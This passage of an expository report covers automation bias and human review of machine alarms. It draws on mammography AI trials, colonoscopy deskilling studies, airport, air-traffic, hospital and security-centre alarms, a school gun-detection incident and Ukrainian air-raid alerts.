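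Trained readers follow wrong advice too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced graded about 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right but only about 45 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced group had only five radiologists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

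The review of complacency and bias concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Kunar's results suggest that instructions can at least reduce it. The finding about teams may matter more for a missile crew, since a wrong classification by the software could mislead both operators at Buckley.

### Before or after the person decides

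Radiologists who used the older marking software normally read the scan unaided, then switched on the marks and looked again. Kunar found in the laboratory that people detected more cancers this way than when the marks were shown from the start. Someone who has already searched the whole image can't be tempted to cut the search short. Consistent with this, eye tracking by Drew and colleagues, which Moher and colleagues cite, showed that people looked at less of the image when the marks were present from the start.

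People who make a decision before hearing a machine's opinion can still be swayed by it. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had volunteers identify enemies and civilians in images, as if they were choosing targets for a drone. After each decision, a robot gave a random opinion, and the volunteers could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. They had seen each image too briefly to be sure of it, and they couldn't look again. People are better placed to judge a machine's opinion if they can recheck the evidence or if they know how often the machine is wrong.

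The two results are consistent if seeing the machine's advice before or after looking affects how people search more than how they judge. People search more thoroughly when they first look without help, but if they are uncertain, they may still defer to the advice that follows.

An unaided first look gives up most of the labour that the machine was meant to save. In pre-screening it isn't possible for the stream as a whole, because the machine has to go first. A reviewer who receives an item from a filter already knows that the filter flagged it, but the software can still withhold the rest of its output. For instance, it could sound the tone and show an object's track, then reveal its own classification only after the operator had entered one. That would take some seconds of the three minutes, but it would give commanders two judgements that were closer to independent. Mixing in some items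 that the filter had rejected would keep reviewers from knowing whether an item had been flagged. It would also catch some of the filter's misses, but it would add work.

### Graded alarms

A yes-or-no alarm sounds the same whether the software has calculated that an event is almost certainly a missile or only slightly suspicious. An alarm with several levels would convey some of that difference, so people could respond immediately to strong alerts and take their time over weak ones. Missile warning crews already report to their commanders this way, with a confidence of none, medium or high.

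The evidence that graded alerts help is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe compared a two-level alert with a three-level one that added a "maybe" for near misses and near hits. In their first experiment, 12 student pilots each used both kinds over two days. On average, they responded to conflicts equally fast with either. The three-level alert made them faster when steering was easy but slower when it was hard. Across both experiments, Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from the third level. An earlier study by Sorkin and colleagues had found the reverse pattern: graded alerts helped people respond to the alerted task when their other task was difficult. In another study, people searched more accurately with graded information, but they had no second task. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe reported in 2017 that marks on images could also work better when they showed how suspicious each spot was than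 when they were simple marks.

A middle alert level has to separate cases that differ in a way the person can use. In the cockpit experiment, "maybe" covered the cases that were hardest to judge, half of which were real conflicts. It prompted busy pilots to look harder but gave them no indication of what to expect. The experiment also had only twelve participants, too few to detect a modest benefit.

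Hedged wording cannot replace graded alarms. In Patterson and Kunar's experiments, "Cancer Likely" appeared on every flagged image, so it gave no more information than "Cancer Present". It sounded less sure, and people's sensitivity was lower with it. Graded alarms are useful to the extent that alerts at different levels have different chances of being true. For ordinary launches, engineers could check this against thousands of cases a year, but they have no cases against which to check a stated 10 or 60 per cent chance of a nuclear attack.

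### Is the pair better than its better member?

A person and a machine with independent evidence should outperform either alone if they combine it well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments to see whether they do. On average, the pairs did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the machine alone. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, as reviewing alarms does. Pairs tended to gain in tasks that involved creating something.

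When people were better at the task than the machine, the two together usually did better than either alone, but when the machine was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. A plausible reason is that whoever makes the final decision has to know when to overrule the machine. People who are good at the task can recognise many of the machine's mistakes, while people who are worse at it reject good advice about as readily as bad.

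The smaller experiments fit this account. In the search for a T, the circles alone were a much weaker guide than a person, but people with the reliable circles had a d′ of 2.87, against 2.12 for people without them. In the gauge experiment, the students knew that the perfect aid made no mistakes, but they still did not report 4 per cent of the failures it announced, and they reported failures in 7 per cent of the trials in which it was silent. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that when an aid's accuracy falls below about 75 per cent, people may keep depending on it even though they would do better to ignore it.

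Most of these comparisons involved AI systems older and weaker than today's. As systems improve, machines will outperform people on more tasks, and on those tasks a human reviewer will probably lower average accuracy unless the reviewer has information the machine lacks. A missile crew often has such information, because it can check with the sensor sites, as in the false alarms that Marsh counted, ask whether anyone has announced a test, or consider what the other country's leaders said that morning. A commander may also accept slightly lower accuracy to have a person approve the decision, because average accuracy counts all errors equally, even though a mistaken launch would be far worse than most.

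### Machine advice in military settings

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents made an initial identification of an aircraft, received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The survey also measured each person's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

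People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Dependence on the AI also varied with the difficulty of the task and with whether the adviser was described as highly competent or less so.

If the same curve held for military personnel, a short course on AI might move some of them from mild distrust to overconfidence. The survey can't show that it would, because it compared different people at one time and didn't train anyone. People who choose to learn a little about AI may have been more trusting to begin with.

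The respondents were also ordinary members of the public who lost nothing by being wrong. An officer has rehearsed procedures, colleagues who can object, and a career at stake, all of which could lead the officer either to check more or to defer more to an approved system. Unlike the medical experiments, the aircraft task resembles missile warning in that the person has little time and a poor view, and often can't find out afterwards who was right.

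## Trials of machine pre-screening in breast cancer screening

The best measurements of machine pre-screening come from breast cancer screening. Radiologists find cancer in only about 6 of every 1,000 women screened, but programmes screen so many women that a trial can still count hundreds of cancers. Researchers can also use cancer registries to find cancers that radiologists missed, because these often cause symptoms and are diagnosed before the woman's next screening. Doctors call a cancer that appears between screenings an *interval cancer*.

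The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many cancers screening missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30 per cent of them on the earlier mammogram. Some missed cancers also grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening, so they are not counted. In a randomised trial these errors should affect both groups about equally, which makes the comparison between groups more reliable than either group's count alone.

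In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, colleagues usually decide the case in a consensus meeting or by arbitration. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests, and a recall that finds no cancer is a false alarm.

Clinics have used software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms since the early 2000s. Large studies of American practice by Fenton and colleagues in 2007 and Lehman and colleagues in 2015 found that this older software did not improve results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) points to its many false marks. Engineers specified the features it looked for, whereas newer systems learn them from large collections of mammograms. The old results are therefore a poor guide to how well today's software detects cancer, though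 they do justify testing it in real clinics.

### The Swedish randomised trial

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes how the AI-supported reading worked. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots on those that scored 8 or more. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, meant to be the riskiest tenth, and one radiologist read the rest. That works out at about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, which fits the 44 per cent fall in readings that the trial reported.

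Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
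| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase when fewer people read the images. Under the protocol, AI-supported reading was to be considered acceptable if the data could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported reading therefore narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results.

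There is stronger evidence that radiologists found a larger share of cancers at screening. False alarms hardly changed, so a looser criterion can't explain the gain. If the signs of cancer that radiologists judge follow bell curves, then d′, which measures how well they tell cancer from its absence, rose from about 2.8 to 3.0.

It is less clear how much the extra detections helped the women. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval would mean only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers, therefore, probably either would have been found at the next screening or would never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous cancer one round earlier may save a life, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the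 extra cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is some evidence that they were dangerous cancers found early. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths or the detection of harmless cancers. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round would suggest that the software had helped radiologists find them early.

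MASAI tested a mild form of pre-screening. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show whether a strict filter would have been safe. It also introduced the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The radiologists were fairly experienced, and they used one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Ciurescu and colleagues list other large randomised trials under way, with 150,000 women in Norway and 400,000 in the United States. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial of 700,000 women that is testing whether software can replace the second reader.

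### Normal tags and late alerts in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study within Germany's screening programme in which radiologists chose whether to use AI. The analysis covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer. The rest formed the control group.

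The software put a "normal" tag on the 57 per cent of mammograms that looked least suspicious, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before they opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, it showed an alert only after a radiologist had read the mammogram and judged it clear. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change the decision or keep it. Laboratory volunteers had found more cancers when they searched before seeing any marks.

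The software prepared alerts for 3,959 women in the AI group. It displayed 2,233 of these alerts, and most of the others presumably concerned mammograms that the radiologist had already judged suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, fewer than half of those shown. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in that group.

The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues' claim that they would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong. The study also can't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for real cancers, and finding out will take two to three years of follow-up.

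The team estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6 per cent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 per cent). The raw rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had used the AI viewer to read the mammograms tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. As a result, the control group had a disproportionately high number of suspicious mammograms.

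The team had not expected this and had to change its analysis plan. It weighted cases differently to make the two groups comparable, which greatly changed the recall results. In the raw data, radiologists recalled more women when they used AI than when they did not (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), but after weighting they recalled slightly fewer (37.4 against 38.3).

In one of several checks on its method, the team analysed a sham treatment that should have had no effect, and found almost none. But weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, and radiologists who chose to use AI may have differed from the others in many ways. Ciurescu and colleagues therefore place much less confidence in such studies than in MASAI, despite PRAIM's larger size.

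### Did readers trust the normal tag too much?

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on those with an alert. Reading faster where cancer is unlikely makes sense, and is complacent only if readers check tagged mammograms less carefully than the remaining risk warrants. The reading times don't show whether this happened, because tagged mammograms are also easier to read and the team couldn't time readers in the control group.

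The number of cancers found is a better hint. The software also classified the control group's mammograms, but the image viewers used for that group did not display the results. The table compares what happened in each group to the mammograms that the software classified as normal.

| Mammograms classified as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
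| Led to a recall | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among these mammograms instead of 20. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifteen. The gap could also arise if radiologists trusted the tag too much. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British readers looked at cancers that an AI system had missed. They typically found 71 per cent of them without the AI and only 39 per cent with it.

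Other figures in the table fit complacency less well. If readers had stopped looking carefully, they should have sent fewer tagged mammograms to consensus meetings, but the share was about the same in both groups. Some of these referrals may have come from a second reader working without the AI. Switching between viewers is another possible cause. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged mammogram had reasons to switch to the usual software before filing the report, and if both readers did so, the case would have counted in the control group. A count of interval cancers in both groups would be better evidence of complacency.

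If complacency explains the whole gap, it made readers miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after accepted alerts. The design could therefore be worthwhile overall even if the tag made readers less careful.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers found among them, about 1 per cent of its total, and detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group. Radiologists would have had 57 per cent fewer mammograms to read, and recalls would have been 15 per cent lower than in the control group. Cancer prevalence among the remaining mammograms would have risen only from about 6 to 14 per 1,000, so most of the benefit would have been saved labour rather than higher prevalence. The calculation can't include any cancers that both the software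 and the readers missed.

### Thresholds and disagreements

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 ways of using the same software on 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. In the GEMINI study, as they called it, only one of the 17 ran live. After the usual double reading, the software flagged mammograms that it classified as suspicious but the radiologists had cleared, and radiologists looked at these again. They reviewed 1,345 mammograms, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine reading. Arbitrators had already considered and cleared four of the 11.

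Fewer than one in a hundred of these flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in eleven of the alerts displayed in PRAIM. Part of the difference is due to the thresholds. GEMINI's software classified 14.6 per cent of all mammograms as suspicious, while PRAIM's prepared alerts for 1.5 per cent. GEMINI's flags also appeared only after two readers, rather than one, had cleared the mammogram. The reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63 per cent of the flags. Their most common reason for dismissing a flag was that the mammogram showed no notable change from an earlier one.

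This extra check alone raised recalls by 11 per cent and workload by 6 per cent. To save work, the team then simulated also letting the software replace the second reader whenever it and the first reader both judged a mammogram clear. In the main combination, detection rose by 10.4 per cent, recalls stayed about level and workload fell by up to 31 per cent. With the same women and software, other combinations had effects on recalls ranging from a 5.6 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. The simulations assume that radiologists would read equally well however the software was used, but the laboratory experiments give reason to doubt this.

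In GEMINI, a coding error kept the mammograms of 4,992 women from reaching the software, and the software could not read another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. Radiologists read all of these in the usual way. In a strict filter, someone would have to make sure that an image the software never examined didn't count as clear.

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering about a million mammograms and found no overall change in cancers detected or in recalls. Eleven of the 13 were not prospective trials, and most of these simulated the use of AI on old images. Such simulations can't count a cancer that the software flagged if nobody investigated it at the time, so the lack of an overall gain doesn't contradict MASAI's results.

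The effect on recalls depended on how clinics used the software. When it sorted mammograms by risk, recalls fell by 11 per cent on average, and most studies reported 44 to 70 per cent fewer first readings. When it replaced one of the two readers, first readings fell by about half, but in two studies the number of cases sent to arbitration roughly quadrupled, so some of the saved work moved to the arbitrators. In a German simulation that recalled every woman flagged by either the software or the radiologist, the recall rate rose from 13 to 25 per cent. The earlier calculation predicted this drawback of the parallel arrangement.

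A Swedish study in the same analysis had radiologists and software read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with the software found 261, and all three together found about 269. Replacing a radiologist with the software reduced consensus discussions by 21 per cent, whereas using it alongside both radiologists increased them by 38 per cent. The software alone would have found about 246 cancers with roughly half as many recalls as two radiologists. The extra human readings therefore found few additional cancers and led to considerably more false alarms.

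Ciurescu and colleagues found the same variation in recalls, from a 20 per cent fall in a Danish programme to a 13 per cent rise in a Spanish one. They attribute it to the choice of threshold and how clinics settle disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. They also describe a British programme in which the supplier's preset threshold produced a recall rate of 48 per cent. Local adjustment cut this to 13 per cent, but a later upgrade to the mammography machines' software roughly tripled it. Google's system also needed a new threshold when 12 British sites ran it on current mammograms, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

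A threshold can therefore become wrong even if the AI system doesn't change. Ciurescu and colleagues suggest monitoring the distribution of the system's scores, which would reveal a shift within weeks, long before anyone could count missed cancers. They also recommend testing each new version on a fixed set of local mammograms with known outcomes.

### Skill after using the machine

None of these trials measured how well radiologists read without AI once they were used to having it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the live picture. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients examined with such software and 40.4 per cent of those examined without it.

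In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software before and after it came into routine use. According to Sánchez, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before and 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, which gives no sign that they missed more cancers, but the numbers are too small to rule that out.

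The study had no randomised control group, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Overwork could explain the result. Doctors also used the software in more than half of the later examinations. If they tended to use it for patients more likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the unaided examinations.

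Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the software, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of patients in those three phases. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and then to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for which doctor did each examination, the less experienced doctors' rates in the first and last phases were almost the same, with no clear loss or gain in skill.

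The Norwegian results make a general loss as large as the Polish one less likely, but they don't rule out a loss under other conditions. The software hadn't improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Polish doctors worked both with and without it during the same three months, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it. People who usually have a machine to point things out may search less actively when it is off, even if they have lost no skill. If that explains the Polish result, the danger is greatest when a machine that people normally use is briefly unavailable, and a clear warning that it is off might help more than retraining.

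## Alarm and screening systems in daily use

Researchers can use cancer registries to find many of the cancers that mammogram readers miss, and some screening trials assigned women to groups at random. Most other alarm systems have no such registries or randomized trials. Their logs record how often an alarm sounded and what people did next, but not the threats that nobody noticed, and there is seldom a similar workplace without the system for comparison.

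### Baggage screening

Most airport screeners will never see a real bomb, so software at many airports adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. This practice is called threat image projection. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, it makes targets less rare and gives screeners frequent feedback, which real threats almost never provide. The laboratory results on inserted targets suggest that both should help.

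The images also let managers score screeners on how many fakes they miss, because the airport knows which bags contain one. But the score applies only to the kinds of threat in the image library. In the laboratory, test targets did little to help people find targets of a different kind, so a screener with a high score could still miss a bomb of an unfamiliar design.

Covert tests use real people carrying real objects. ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover testers from the U.S. Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one test, a metal detector correctly gave an alarm, but the officer who then searched the tester by hand missed the fake explosive taped to his back and dismissed the alarm. The 67 failures cover the whole checkpoint, including hand searches, so they don't measure how often people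 watching X-ray images miss a threat. The testers also knew the procedures they were trying to beat.

Some newer scanners look for explosives automatically. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested working screeners from two airports with and without this automation. Experienced screeners were already good at finding home-made bombs, and the automation helped them only with bare explosive material. It helped screeners in their first year find more of both. Detection was best when screeners could not overrule the machine's alarm, although false alarms rose slightly. Screeners who could review the alarms had presumably cleared some correct ones. The test used prepared images because real explosives are too rare to measure the effect at a working checkpoint.

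### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get real alarms often enough for researchers to study how they respond. Their software projects the paths of aircraft and gives a conflict alert when it predicts that two will soon come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts, 47 per cent of which were false.

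Wickens and colleagues found no sign of a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not ignore more of the true alerts or respond to them later, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. The study also found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

That helps explain why the false alerts did so little harm. Keeping aircraft apart is the controller's main job, and a controller who is already watching two converging aircraft doesn't need an alert to notice them. When an alert sounds, the controller can check it against the radar picture. More than half of the alerts were true, so responding was usually worthwhile. False alarms did slow people down in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, but there the raw data were deliberately hard to read and people had another task to do.

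The study sampled only moments when an alert sounded, so it can't show how controllers cope when the software misses a conflict. It also compared facilities that may have differed in more than their rate of false alerts. If the busiest ones had both the most false alerts and the most skilled controllers, that skill could have hidden a cry-wolf effect.

False alerts are more common in air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91 per cent of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisance alerts. They based the estimates partly on how often controllers responded, which makes it hard to tell a useless alert from a useful one that a controller ignored.

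*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period in upper airspace over West Africa and judged 313 of them false. A cry-wolf effect seems much more likely there than in the facilities that Wickens and colleagues studied, but two true alerts are too few to show whether controllers respond more slowly to such alerts. The same problem is worse in missile warning, which has no true alarms at all.

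### Hospital alarms

In intensive care, machines track each patient's heartbeat, breathing and oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading leaves its set range. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites counts of 950 to 987 alarm events per patient per day, about one every 90 seconds. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a lower figure, 150 to 400, for the alarms that nurses must respond to.

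Estimates of how many alarms are false differ even more. The second source puts the share at 86 to 99.5 per cent, while the first cites a study in which 70.8 per cent of alarms were valid and 15.3 per cent were false. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "false". If a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds, the alarm is valid because the level did fall, but nobody needs to act. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* uses an international standard under which an alarm is "actionable" if staff are expected to step in within a set time to prevent or reverse a decline. Fewer than 23 per cent of intensive care alarms meet that test.

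A better sensor would reduce the alarms caused by a loose electrode but not those caused by a brief, real dip. To reduce those, the hospital has to change the limit or make the machine wait a few seconds before it sounds. Missile warning systems also get both kinds of alarm, the first from solar glare and the second from harmless test launches.

There is some evidence that nurses respond more slowly after many useless alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital, where 87 per cent of alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more such alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The cry-wolf effect could explain this, but so could workload, because a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may be busier. The nurse may also know that a particular child's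 monitor sounds whenever the child moves, in which case a slow response is reasonable.

The number of deaths is equally hard to interpret. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* notes that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths. This count leaves out deaths that nobody connected with an alarm, and there is no matching count of patients saved by alarms.

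Some hospitals have cut their alarms. Whalen and colleagues (2014) describe a heart unit at Boston Medical Center that removed duplicate alarms and changed the heart-rate limits so that any alarm that sounded called for action. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the staff reported no harm from missed events. The result shows that a unit can remove most of its alarms without obvious trouble, but it is weaker evidence that the change was safe, because the study compared only one unit before and after the change, and a pilot lasting weeks could easily miss a rare death.

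### Network security centres

Large organisations employ analysts to watch their computer networks for intruders. Software raises alerts, often tens of thousands a day, and the analysts work out which are real. *CORTEX* (2025) cites false-positive rates approaching 99 per cent, but also industry reports of 40 to 45 per cent.

The higher figure comes from *99% False Positives* (2022), in which Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic asked analysts about their work. It is based on the analysts' answers, not on a count of checked alerts. The analysts also said that many alarms had correctly detected unusual activity that had a legitimate explanation, such as an employee running an unfamiliar program. Like the brief dip in oxygen, these alarms are accurate but call for no action.

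Centres have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for this work. In the longest field study described in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common use, at 31 per cent of queries, was to understand a computer command, and another 22 per cent were about writing or editing text. Only some of the analysts kept using it. The analysts mostly used the model as a reference, so the study shows little about what happens when a model decides which alerts a person sees.

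Evidence on that more ambitious use comes mainly from tests in which the correct answers are already known, unlike in a working centre. The same survey lists a system that cut false positives by 40 per cent on a standard set of simulated attacks by insiders. *CORTEX* splits the investigation among several AI agents, each with its own role, and its developers report substantially fewer false positives than with a single agent.

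*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is a qualitative study of 25 people who work in security centres. Practitioners have traditionally complained about false positives, but the study found that as they hand more work to language models, they worry more that relying too much on the models will make them miss attacks. The study can't show how many attacks they have missed.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a centre would struggle to find out how often its AI system dismisses real alerts. Suppose the centre gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which 1 per cent are real, and the AI dismisses 95 per cent of the false alerts and 2 per cent of the real ones. Analysts now have 593 alerts to review, and about one in six is real instead of one in a hundred. The 9,407 alerts the AI dismissed include two real ones. If analysts checked a random 100 of the dismissed alerts every day, they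 would find a real one about once every seven weeks, so they would need months of checking to notice that the AI's miss rate had doubled.

Checking the dismissed alerts that came closest to the threshold would find ordinary misses faster. It would not help find an attack that the AI classified as harmless with high confidence, which is the result a skilled intruder would aim for.

### Gun detection in schools

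Hundreds of American schools use software that pre-screens security camera footage for guns. ZeroEyes, one of the suppliers, told Undark that its reviewers see no live video and that their screens stay blank until the software flags a gun (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026).

The schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use a similar system from Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras. Trained safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or notify the police. On 20 October 2025, outside Kenwood High School, the software flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

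| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

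Police pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him, even though the reviewers had reached the right answer within two minutes.

The state's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, reported the findings. The alert had gone to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video, then paused it and zoomed in. According to the inspector general, someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

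The school system designed the review so that an alert would reach the police only if both the software and the safety staff judged it real. But it also sent every alert to other people "for awareness" before anyone had reviewed it, and those people could call the police themselves. In practice, either the safety staff or a worried principal could set off an armed response. Adding a more accurate reviewer would not have helped, because the principal didn't know what the reviewers had decided.

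Information was also lost at each step. The software had flagged an object that might be a gun, and the safety staff had decided that it was not one, but the officers received a report of a person with a weapon. They had less reason to doubt that report than anyone who had seen the original alert. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* notes that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

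The simplest remedy would be to hold each alert until a reviewer has confirmed it, but that would delay it by a minute or two, which matters if the gun is real. The inspector general instead recommended that the schools review how many people receive alerts, move staff from text messages to the company's app and train them twice a year. The investigators could not verify earlier in-person training because nobody could produce attendance records. A later alert at Parkville High School, in the same county, also led to a police search that ended in an all-clear, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database.

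Staff in Baltimore County had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent had required a call to the police. The principal took this one seriously despite that record. When most alarms are false, the cry-wolf effect is one danger, but a single person who still believes the alarms can also be enough to cause harm.

Misses usually become known only after a shooting. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a classmate while Omnilert's software was running. The company told Undark that the gun was never in view of a camera running the software. A survivor has since sued the company, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. If a student carries a hidden gun all day and takes it home, nobody counts a miss. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well such commercial systems work, so there is no good estimate of their hit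 rate.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Public air-raid alerts offer the largest test of whether people stop responding to alarms. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to see how people moved in the minutes around more than 3,000 alerts. The alerts were sent between March and September 2022 through a government-backed phone app and other channels.

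People's movement increased sharply after an alert but not before it, so the alert was probably the cause. But the response was much weaker from July to September than in the spring.

The team tested several innocent explanations for the decline. One was that people had learned to go to a nearby basement instead of running to a distant shelter, in which case their phones should have dropped in altitude after alerts. The phones did so early in the war, but by late summer the drop had almost vanished. Another was that people were staying at home behind two walls, as the government advised, but the decline was nearly identical among people who were away from home throughout the alert.

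The researchers grouped the alerts by how many recent ones in the area had been followed by an attack. The response fell just as much where false alarms were relatively few, which suggests that people were not responding less simply because they had learned that most local alerts came to nothing. The response fell most among people who had recently spent the longest time under alert.

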